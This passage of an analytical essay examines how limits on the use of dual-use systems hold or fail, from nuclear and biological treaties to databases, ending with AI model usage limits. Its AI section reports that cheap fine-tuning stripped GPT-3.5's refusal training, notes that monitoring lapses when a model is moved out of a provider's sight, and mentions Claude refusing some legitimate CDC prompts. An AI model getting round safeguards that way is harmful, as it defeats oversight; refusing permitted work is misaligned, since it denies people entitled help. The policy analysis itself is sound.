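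Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that they have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA cannot locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told member states in November that the agency could not rule out diversion. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports Iranian talk of enriching to 90 per cent but no verified evidence of an effort to build a bomb.

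By the same arithmetic, the missing 60 per cent uranium would yield about 290 kg at 90 per cent, which fits Grossi's estimate of as many as ten bombs. Enriching enough of it for one bomb takes only about 126 more units. If a modern centrifuge does five units a year, 174 of them could do this in under eight weeks, and a hall for 174 centrifuges is easy to hide. Nobody outside Iran knows how many working centrifuges it has left. The IAEA also doesn't know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, says diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels there.

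In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the American president is threatening to attack it, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for air strikes. The Business Times notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months. The bombing may well have lengthened *B* by destroying centrifuges, but it also removed the inspectors, so *D* could now be anything from days to years.

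### North Korea's frozen reactor

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to producing bomb material. The freeze covered a small working reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction, and the plant that separated plutonium from spent fuel. North Korea had just removed about 8,000 spent fuel rods from the small reactor. American technicians helped seal them in cans, which stayed in a cooling pond at Yongbyon, monitored by IAEA inspectors. The rods were to be shipped abroad at a later stage of the deal.

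That stage never came. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and fuel oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards. In December North Korea broke the seals, covered or removed the cameras and sent the inspectors home. The reactor was running again by the end of February 2003, and by that autumn North Korea said it had reprocessed all the rods. They contained perhaps 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for around five bombs. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

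North Korea undid the main parts of the eight-year freeze in less than a year. It needed no new technology because it had kept the reactor, the separation plant and the rods. The breach was detected almost immediately because North Korea broke the seals openly. The United States and its allies had no response they were willing to carry out in time, least of all a war that might have destroyed Seoul. The enrichment work was a form of rerouting because it offered another path to a bomb while the plutonium plants were sealed and idle.

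Although the freeze was a limit on use, it also ended up limiting how much plutonium North Korea could produce. American officials had expected the two larger reactors to produce enough for dozens of bombs a year, but after eight years without work, the reactors had deteriorated so badly that North Korea never finished them. The small reactor remained usable because it was complete and needed little more than fresh fuel and maintenance.

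### A weapons programme inside the drug industry

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A government may therefore grow anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Both uses require much the same equipment, and the convention has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. Around the time it signed, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. At its height, Biopreparat employed some 30,000 people at dozens of institutes and factories. Some produced medicines and vaccines, while others worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, Biopreparat attached an anthrax plant to a factory that made agricultural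 products. The plant's former director, Ken Alibek, said it could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in a single wartime campaign.

Biopreparat's founders reversed the usual order of redirection. They built its peaceful part to hide its military part, rather than converting a peaceful industry to weapons after a treaty failed. An outsider who photographed a fermenter or read a delivery note for growth medium would have learned very little about its purpose. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence services suspected the truth but could not prove it until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British experts toured several sites in 1991, their hosts still insisted that the work was peaceful. Boris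 Yeltsin admitted the violation the following year.

Detecting the Soviet biological weapons program took about fifteen years and depended on an insider. Breakout time hardly matters in such a case, because the Soviet Union had the weapons before anyone could respond. Chemical weapons plants also overlap with ordinary industry, but the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections and requires states to destroy or convert the plants.

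### New START

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers at 800, including those not in use. Neither side had to destroy the warheads it removed from its missiles.

Under the treaty, a party could reduce its count of launchers by converting them so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. The US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 *Ohio*-class submarines, and the Air Force made some of its B-52 bombers conventional only. In February 2018 Russia objected that it could not confirm that 56 tubes and 41 bombers, some of them in storage, were incapable of nuclear use. The converted bombers still look and fly the same, so the dispute over them concerned small internal parts. The Americans replied that the conversions met the treaty's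 requirements.

Those parts are cheap. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* lists wiring, connection boxes and switches for the nuclear codes as what is needed to restore the bombers' nuclear role. The Air Force estimates the cost at $4.5 million, according to Albon (2024), *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*. Il Giornale counts 30 active B-52s in the conventional group. Even if the money covered only ten of them, the cost would be $450,000 per aircraft, a tiny fraction of the price of a new bomber. In terms of the earlier model, the permitted aircraft already has nearly everything the forbidden one requires.

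Verification weakened before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that Russia had then stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces. For the treaty's last three years, each side had to rely mainly on satellites and other intelligence to check the other.

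New START expired on 5 February 2026. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but received no answer. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* wrote that the two countries had no treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on limiting their arsenals. Both accounts could be right, since a six-month deal made in February would have ended in August.

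Within weeks of the expiry, the US Air Force said it was ready to restore the nuclear role of all its B-52s and put more warheads on its land-based missiles if ordered to. Its 400 Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead each but originally carried up to three. Some would first need new mountings, and Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52* says it is unclear how long this would take or what it would cost. Congress had authorised but not required the change to the bombers, and in February nobody had formally decided to expand the force.

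The United States already has about 1,770 deployed warheads and 1,930 in reserve, some of which it plans to retire by 2030, according to estimates by Hans Kristensen and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, published in Topwar.ru's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*. It dismantled an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023. Russia also holds a large reserve. In July 2026, its envoy in Geneva blamed the end of New START on America's wish to use its reserve capacity, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The United States gives a different reason, that China is expanding its arsenal and should be part of any new treaty.

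New START held for most of its life, although by the inequality it should have been very unstable, because either side could have broken out in months or even weeks. One reason is that each side had its own reserve and could respond as fast as the other broke out. Another is that adding a few hundred warheads to an arsenal that can already destroy a country brings little advantage. A short breakout time is much more dangerous in a case like Iran's, where a first bomb would greatly change the strategic situation.

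According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), another Russian state-media report, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They also repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. That statement does not limit warheads or launchers.

### How states leave a treaty

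New START expired on a fixed date, but most arms treaties have no end date and let parties withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit terms of eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment. None of the agreements defined a success condition that would end the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly covered states that wanted to leave before the goal had been reached.

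Since the 1960s, arms control treaties have usually allowed a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give notice and explain what those events are. Because each party judges its own interests, the test rules out very few withdrawals, but a government must still give its reasons in public.

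| Treaty | Notice | Reason required? | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | No | Japan, 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Three months | Yes | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | Yes | United States, 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| New START | Three months | Yes | Nobody |

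Governments would be more reluctant to sign a treaty they could never leave, and a withdrawal clause gives a dissatisfied government an alternative to cheating. If a state announces its departure and keeps the rules during the notice period, *N*, it cannot have the weapon until *N* plus the time needed to build it, *B*, has passed. The other parties don't have to detect a violation first, so they can use all of that time to respond. Two years' notice was a useful warning to navies that needed four years to build a battleship. The six months' notice before the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 mattered less, because the country needed another two years to install its first long-range interceptors in Alaska. When the remaining work takes only weeks, the notice period provides nearly all the warning.

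North Korea showed how short that warning can be. It gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and would therefore leave the treaty the next day. Many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. Their legal objection may be correct, but it did not stop North Korea from removing the fuel rods from the pond.

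The Washington treaty was unusual because Japan's notice of termination ended it for every party, which freed the other navies from its limits too. If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to withdraw only if all the others consent, the drafters intended to allow it, or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving a treaty, but only under narrow conditions.

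Iran has not given notice that it will leave the NPT. By October 2026 its parliament had registered ten proposals to withdraw, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. In late November the head of the parliament's security committee said parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided to leave. The foreign ministry replied that the government had not decided to do so, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*. Three months' notice would be much longer than Iran's last known breakout time, but it would help other governments only if Iran let inspectors monitor its uranium during those months. Iran is not letting them do so now.

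### Why some weapons are easier to control

Politics explains much of this history, but the technology also affects what kind of treaty is possible. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so dual use itself cannot explain why some treaties succeed and others never get written. They look instead at two properties that vary between technologies.

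*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on the equipment's appearance, whether military and civilian versions share a development path, where and how states deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. When distinguishability is low, other states need more information to detect a breach. *Integration* is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. When integration is high, an inspector checking one weapon may learn secrets about many others, so states are less willing to let inspectors in.

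Vaynman and Volpe expect arms treaties to have the best prospects when a technology's military uses are easy to recognise and it has few other roles. Nuclear technology also has few other roles, but its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, so treaties require intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate. Military warships and aircraft are easy to recognise, but the technology is widely used, so states tend to rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors may see. Prospects are worst when military uses are hard to recognise and the technology is widely used, because states need inspections that they dare not accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

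Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some had changed over time. They judged that most of the episodes strongly supported the theory. Long-range rockets are their best example. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans therefore wanted inspections at both kinds of site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellites had also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 intelligence estimate that credited the visible differences between the rockets.

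The theory explains the design of the treaties above fairly well. The naval powers did without inspectors because anyone could tell a battleship from a merchant ship. Iran accepted almost daily inspections of nuclear sites that revealed little about the rest of its armed forces. Biotechnology falls in the dead zone, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no means of verification. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as moderate support for their theory because it is so badly flawed. This is generous, since the theory predicted that states would reach no agreement at all, and it becomes hard to refute if both a missing treaty and a weak one confirm it.

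Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains less about how treaties fail. A *Mogami* cruiser is a warship whether its guns are small or big, and a B-52 is a military aircraft whether it is equipped for conventional or nuclear weapons. In these cases the treaty distinguished between two military uses, so the gap between military and civilian uses was not relevant. Of the properties they list, the speed of conversion matters most here, because it largely determines the breakout time. Their theory also deliberately leaves out politics, which ended New START even though long-range rockets belong to their most favourable group.

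Iran raises a more serious problem. Vaynman and Volpe recognised that inspections could help an enemy choose targets among nuclear facilities, but considered this a modest risk because the information would reveal little about other forces. A government that expects to be bombed, however, may want to hide the location of its nuclear facilities more than anything else. How much an inspection endangers a state therefore depends on both the technology and what its adversaries are likely to do with the results.

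Vaynman and Volpe also place military AI in the dead zone, because they expect it to look like civilian AI and to spread through every part of the economy and the armed forces. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities for such technologies. That would be a use limit, and they concede its main drawback, that other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

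## Systems that were dismantled or designed not to be redirected

Vaynman and Volpe advise states to limit behaviour in the dead zone and leave capabilities alone, but that kind of rule failed in most of the cases discussed so far. Those cases are still weak evidence for the strong reading of the argument against use limits, because limits that hold attract little attention. A sceptic can also challenge the argument's first premise, that infrastructure outlasts the policy it was built under. Governments have destroyed systems they could have kept, and engineers have sometimes left out the part a later user would want.

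### Why failed limits are easier to find

This selection problem can badly mislead readers. Suppose 1,000 systems operate under use limits, and people eventually redirect 50 of them. Journalists, auditors and historians describe 60 per cent of the redirections but only 1 per cent of the systems that stay within their limits. A reader will find 30 accounts of failure and nine or ten of success, and may conclude that about three quarters of limits fail, when the true figure is 5 per cent. If people had redirected 500 of the systems, the reader would find 300 accounts of failure and five of success, so failures would outnumber successes in the literature in both cases.

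Secrecy inflates the count of systems whose limits held. Nobody counting in 1990, for example, would have known of the Census Bureau's 1943 disclosure. Recent systems are also hard to classify, because a limit that has held for five years may fail in the sixth. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they handle it by counting the years each patient has survived so far.

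A fair test of use limits could work the same way. A researcher would list every database that a parliament had set up with a purpose clause over, say, thirty years, follow each from its first day, and record when anyone first used it for an excluded purpose. If 100 databases had run for an average of twelve years and 24 had been redirected, the rate would be 24 in 1,200 database-years, or 2 per cent a year. The fourth premise depends on a rate like this, which cannot be calculated from a collection of scandals.

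A collection of successes cannot provide it either, but the cases below show what people did to make a limit last.

### The National Identity Register

The Identity Cards Act 2006 set up a register of people in the United Kingdom to go with a new identity card. The register could record a person's names, past and present addresses, residential status and identity numbers, as well as each time officials gave this information to someone. The government built it for millions of people, but it held records on 15,000 when a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office in May 2010 and scrapped the scheme.

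Parliament forbade further use of the register, and the new law, under the heading *Repeal of Identity Cards Act 2006*, gave the Secretary of State two months to destroy everything in it. A government news story, *ID card database destroyed* (2011), reports that about 500 hard drives and 100 backup tapes were magnetically wiped and shredded, and were then to be incinerated. The immigration minister, Damian Green, helped shred the last drives on 10 February 2011. His statement to Parliament, *Cancellation of the ID card scheme and destruction of the National Identity* (Green, 2011), put the cost of decommissioning the systems and destroying the data at £375,000, or £25 per cardholder. Ending and amending the suppliers' contracts cost another £2.253 million. Green placed the contractors' signed certificates of destruction in the parliamentary library.

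The register outlasted the policy behind it by about nine months, so the first premise is not always true. But this system was easy to destroy because it was new and nearly empty, and hardly anybody relied on it. The cardholders lost what they had paid, since the law offered no refunds. If the scheme had run for fifteen years, banks, employers and the police would have built their routines around it and objected to its destruction.

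The government kept related powers and records that were still in use. UK Parliament's *Identity Documents Act 2010* (2010), the repealing law, re-enacted some of the old data-sharing provisions for verifying information. Green still supported biometric residence permits for foreigners, according to SecureIDNews' *UK immigration minister destroys remaining identity hard drives* (2011).

In September 2025 another prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital identity document for every employee. The government's budget watchdog estimated the cost at about £1.8 billion over three years. The new scheme was technically different from the old register, which no longer existed, so this figure is not the cost of restoring it. The government had to consult the public and prepare a bill, according to Computer Weekly's *King's Speech paves the way for digital ID*. It gave up the compulsory part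 in January 2026 after protests. In July the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that he would drop the scheme on taking office, according to The Straits Times' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme*. Opponents had ten months to defeat the scheme before it was built, which put them in a much better position than if they had been contesting the use of an existing system.

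### Destroying and converting chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to destroy their declared chemical weapons and to destroy or convert the plants that made them.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the destruction of chemical weapons. According to OPCW (2025), a state must irreversibly convert its chemicals into a form unsuitable for making weapons, and must process shells and other munitions so that nobody can use them again. The state chooses the method and pays for it, but inspectors must be able to verify the process. For chemical weapons plants, the treaty text published by the OPCW requires the state to submit a yearly plan naming the buildings and equipment it will destroy, and to report the results within 90 days of the end of the year.

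Fourteen states declared 97 chemical weapons production plants. India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, NACWC, counts 74 that states destroyed and 23 that they converted to peaceful work, seven of which inspectors still monitor. According to a United Nations conference paper, this work ended in 2018. Destroying the weapons themselves took 26 years and cost much more than governments had expected. Eight states had declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The original deadline was 2007, but the United States did not destroy the last of the agents until 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, Chemistry World reported.

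Conversion needed special rules because a former nerve-agent plant that makes pesticides might still have a large latent capacity to make weapons. Under the convention, the owner must destroy the specialised equipment and leave the plant no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other plant used for peaceful purposes. Inspectors may visit for ten years after they certify the conversion, and the member states then decide whether to continue the inspections. In the earlier model, these rules lower *s*, the share of the forbidden capability that the permitted system supplies, to the level of an ordinary chemical works. *s* stays above zero because any country with a chemical industry has some of what it would need to make chemical weapons.

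Inspectors can only watch a state destroy the chemical weapons it has declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but international investigators concluded that its government used sarin in 2017. In September 2017, inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared weapons. Less than six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it. A laboratory can make the few grams needed for an assassination, but an army that wanted hundreds of tonnes would have to build new plants, and other states would have a fair chance of noticing.

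### Contact tracing without a contact list

Designers can also limit what data a system will hold before they build it, rather than destroying the system later. In April 2020, Apple and Google designed a contact-tracing method for phones to warn people about infectious contacts without anyone compiling the kind of records that TraceTogether gave Singapore's government.

Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out the method. Suppose Anna and Ben, who don't know each other, sit side by side on a train:

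1. Each day Anna's phone generates a random 16-byte key. It keeps the keys from the last 14 days.
2. The phone derives a second key from the daily key and uses it to encrypt the number of the current ten-minute interval. The result is an identifier that looks random, which the phone broadcasts over Bluetooth.
3. The phone replaces the identifier about every 15 minutes, according to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*, so that nobody can follow Anna by listening for a constant signal.
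4. Ben's phone stores the identifiers it hears. It cannot tell whose they are, or whether any two came from the same phone.
5. If Anna tests positive and agrees to share, her phone uploads her recent daily keys to a server. If she never tests positive, the keys never leave her phone.
6. The server sends the keys of everyone who has tested positive to all participating phones.
7. Ben's phone recalculates the 144 identifiers that each key could have produced in a day and looks for them among those it has stored, allowing for a time difference of up to two hours. If it finds a match, it can warn him.

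Fourteen daily keys give 2,016 possible identifiers for each infected person, which a phone can check quickly. Ben's phone does all the matching, so the server never receives a record that he met Anna. A detective with a warrant for the server's contents would get random numbers from people who had tested positive, but no record of who met whom.

The detective might learn more from the phones. If the police seized both and could extract the data, they could check whether Anna's keys generated any of the identifiers stored on Ben's phone. But they would already have to suspect that the two had met, and they would have to repeat the work for every further pair. Under the TraceTogether design, an officer could ask about one person and receive a record of that person's contacts.

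Some of the protection still depends on promised limits on use. Google instructs server operators not to keep data about the uploads, which might reveal where a key came from. Google also promises, in *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy*, that only public health authorities will use the system, and only for the pandemic. Apple and Google's restraint is another such limit, because the code that generates the keys is part of the phone's operating system. A health ministry's app cannot change that code, but the companies could release an update that reported every contact to a central server.

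The design would do rather little to stop such an update from collecting contacts from the day of its release onward. But the update could not assemble a national list of everyone who had met the month before, because the identifiers would be scattered over millions of phones and most of the keys would be gone.

The decentralised design also prevented health officials from seeing the pattern of contacts in an outbreak or calling the people at risk, and some governments wanted to do both. Britain began with a centralised app but abandoned it in June 2020, partly because Apple restricted how such apps could use Bluetooth on iPhones. Apple and Google had largely decided a question of public health policy for an elected government.

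### German lorry tolls

Germany kept its lorry toll records and relied on law to limit their use. Since January 2005, its motorway toll for heavy lorries has generated data on each vehicle's number plate and route, and the time and place of payment. Checks on the road can add a photograph of the vehicle and the driver's name. Detectives could use these records to reconstruct a lorry's movements. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a legal opinion by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), covers the early history.

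Germany's first toll law provided only that the data were to be used exclusively for collecting the toll and checking payment. In August 2003, before any lorry had paid the toll, a thief took a lorry already fitted with the toll equipment, and a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of the system's data. The court read the limit narrowly in light of the code of criminal procedure. It thus reinterpreted the law, as happened with the word "relevant" in the United States, but its decision was public. The federal data-protection commissioner proposed a clarification, and in late 2004 parliament added a sentence that ruled out any transfer, use or seizure of the data under other laws.

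That sentence is a statutory exemption of the kind Singapore's contact-tracing data lacked. The toll law's ban prevailed over the police exceptions in the general laws on data protection and criminal procedure because the toll law was more specific and more recent.

In 2005 a driver used his lorry to kill someone, and the restriction prevented investigators from using toll data to look for him. The federal interior minister announced a bill to lift it. The Humanistische Union, a civil-liberties group, objected in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that the restriction applied. The research service thought the ban might be constitutionally doubtful if toll data were the only possible way to solve a capital crime, but saw no sign that they were in this case. It also suggested that parliament consider bringing the toll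 law into line with general data-protection law, which allowed exceptions for prosecuting crime.

Parliament did not open the toll data to the police. A new toll statute in 2011 kept the ban on police use, and later amendments have mostly dealt with running the toll. One bill in the Bundestag clarified the use of the data as evidence in toll proceedings and for statistics. *Mautnetz und Lkw-Verkehr*, a twice-yearly report by the responsible agency, BALM, and the operator, Toll Collect, uses the data to study freight traffic. In 2025 the government proposed a phone app that would send a lorry's status to the operator every five to ten minutes. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2025), gave toll inspectors access to the resulting data but gave the police no new access. The amendment appeared in the federal law gazette on 1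 December (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025).

The tightened rule has lasted more than twenty years, although the equipment works, the police have had an obvious motive to use the data, and giving them access would take little more than a database query. This counts against the strong reading. Part of the reason is probably constitutional law. In 1983 Germany's constitutional court ruled that when the state compels people to supply personal data, the legislature must define the purpose precisely. A government that wanted to open the toll records would therefore have to expect a court challenge as well as a vote. The commissioner's office was also watching, and acted on a decision by one local court.

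The police instead set up their own number plate readers along the motorways, and in 2013 they caught a lorry driver who had fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles over several years. This was rerouting, but on a small scale compared with searching every lorry journey in the country. It was also slow, and the driver remained at large in the meantime.

### DNA profiles and custody photographs

Courts have found that British police were keeping two collections unlawfully. By 2008 police in England and Wales could take DNA from almost anyone they arrested and keep it indefinitely, even if the person was never convicted. That December the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* that this blanket policy violated the right to private life. One applicant had been arrested at eleven and was later acquitted, and prosecutors had dropped the case against the other.

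The UK's Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 required the police to delete the DNA profiles of most people who had not been convicted, and to destroy everyone's original samples within six months of taking them. By the time the main rules took effect in October 2013, the authorities had deleted more than 1.7 million profiles and destroyed over seven million samples.

Police use of custody photographs, by contrast, expanded after a court ruled against keeping some of them. In June 2012 the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police were acting unlawfully by keeping photographs of people who were arrested but never convicted. The judges left the force to revise its policy and expected this to take months, not years. Instead, in 2014 the police added face recognition to a national database that already held photographs from forces across the country. By July 2016 the software could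 search more than 16 million images, and nobody could say how many showed people without a conviction. Officers had once needed a name to find a photograph, but they could now use the database to identify a stranger. Naarttijärvi described how better technology can make a permitted act more intrusive, but in this case a court had already found that storing some of the photographs was unlawful.

In 2017 the government decided that people without a conviction could ask the police to delete their photographs, and that the police should normally agree. Few people asked, and many presumably didn't know the police still had their picture.

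The cost of deletion explains some of the difference. DNA profiles were in one national database linked to the national record of convictions, so a computer could apply most of the rules. The photographs were in dozens of local systems, most without such a link. Ministers said staff would have to review the images by hand and that the expense would be hard to justify.

But cost depends partly on what the law requires. Deleting the DNA records also meant reprogramming police computers, and the police did it because a statute required them to. They had no such statutory duty to delete the photographs, and the High Court's judgment, which concerned one force's policy, did not set a deadline for deletion or order any spending.

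Outside supervision also differed. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers supervised Britain's response to the *Marper* judgment, and the 2012 Act created a Biometrics Commissioner to oversee police use of DNA and fingerprints. The commissioner repeatedly criticised the handling of photographs but had no statutory power over them. Cost, legal duty and supervision all favoured the same outcome in each case, so the comparison cannot show how much each mattered. The statute seems the most important, because it gave the police a reason to pay for deletion and gave the commissioner rules to enforce.

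### Degrees of irreversibility

None of these measures made rebuilding impossible. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, which the earlier model can express. If the system never existed, a later user's cost is *R* for getting round the rule plus the full cost *C* of building the system. Dismantling an existing system gives less protection than never building it, because people remember how they built it. Let *k* be the share of *C* that the remaining staff, designs, suppliers and related systems would save a later user. The later user's cost is then *R* + (1 − *k*)*C*. Dismantling therefore adds (*s* − *k*)*C* to the protection that a use limit gives, where *s* is the share of *C* that a working system would save. If *s* is nine tenths and *k* is three tenths, dismantling adds six tenths of *C*.

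The value of *k* can be high. When the NSA decommissioned its equipment for collecting call records, the phone companies went on keeping the records for billing. After Britain scrapped its identity register, it still had passport files and firms that knew how to build another. But *k* usually falls over time as people retire and forget. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material, to refurbish nuclear warheads. It had dismantled the plant, kept few records of the process, and lost most of the people who understood it. Engineers took years to relearn how to make the material, which the country had last produced in the 1980s. New technology makes rebuilding easier by reducing *C*, since a phone and a cloud account can now do much of what once needed a machine room.

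An agency can buy a new server, but it cannot recover a record of the past once every copy has gone. To restore the deleted DNA profiles, the police would have to find 1.7 million people again, and they would have no legal ground for taking a sample from most of them. Deletion is harder to verify than the demolition of a chemical plant, however. Inspectors can see that a plant is rubble, and nobody can duplicate one overnight, whereas a database fits on a few drives. The certificates in the parliamentary library are therefore reliable only if the contractors were honest and knew where all the copies were.

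### What dismantling gives up

The systems that governments destroy are not typical. Britain's register had few users, and by the 1990s the American armed forces had little wish to fight with nerve gas. A government will rationally dismantle a system only if

*pH* > *V* + *D*

where *p* is the chance that somebody redirects it, *H* the harm if they do, *V* the value of its permitted uses and *D* the cost of taking it apart. For the identity register, *V* was close to zero and *D* was under £3 million, so even a modest fear of misuse was enough. The German toll brings in billions of euros a year, and no plausible fear of what the police might do with lorry records would persuade a finance minister to give it up. The first premise is therefore most reliable for the systems that people find most useful, which are also the ones that others are most likely to want.

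Often a government can remove the dangerous part of a system and keep most of its value. Parliament required the police to delete the DNA profiles of people without convictions but let them keep those of convicted offenders. The owners of 23 chemical plants kept factories they could use. Even these choices harm some people, since some of those whose profiles were deleted will later commit crimes that a match would have solved. German toll law generally requires prompt deletion but allows the operator and the authorities to keep some records for three to six years for operations and checks. Shortening that period would leave fewer records that a future government could open to the police, but it would also make it harder to recover unpaid tolls and settle disputes with hauliers.

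## Limits on how AI models may be used

Companies and governments limit what people may do with general-purpose AI models rather than delete the models. Deleting one to prevent a single misuse would also end all the other uses offered by the company that sells it.

AI models are unusually easy to redirect. A large language model consists mainly of *weights*, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The same weights can translate a contract, write software or summarise an intercepted phone call, and a user switches between these tasks by typing a different instruction. In the model introduced earlier, *s* (the share of the cost already covered) is close to 1 for anything a language model can already do.

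If a model does a task badly or refuses it, anyone who holds the weights can *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere spent less than 20 US cents fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, although OpenAI had trained it to refuse such instructions. OpenAI could have screened the examples because it ran the model on its own servers, but nobody can screen what people do with weights they have downloaded.

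For many of the uses that worry people, the AI model is only one component. An autonomous weapon also needs sensors, an airframe and extensive testing, and mass surveillance needs data about large numbers of people. A private user has none of these, but an army or an intelligence service may already have them all.

### Where a limit can sit

The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, the software is much weaker. It records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot block anything.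 The court called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic can neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the military uses the model.

A statute can add a further limit from outside. The five kinds differ mainly in who can remove them:

| Where the limit sits | Who can remove it | What removal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The company | A new text on its website |
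| Contract | Company and customer together | An amendment, often confidential |
| Training | The company, or anyone who holds the weights | A new model or some fine-tuning |
| Monitoring by the provider | The company, or a customer who runs the model on its own computers | Switching it off or moving the model out of the provider's sight |
| Statute | The legislature | A vote, unless officials reinterpret the wording |

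Training is the only one of these that changes the model itself, but it is imprecise because a model receives the request and usually not the purpose. A request to summarise a hundred phone calls looks much the same whether or not a judge approved the wiretaps. Training can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

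Monitoring can detect patterns across thousands of requests, but only if the customer lets the provider see those requests. Intelligence agencies usually will not allow that, so providers are least able to monitor the customers that have the most data.

### Company policies that changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. It said some national-security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to secure widely used software.

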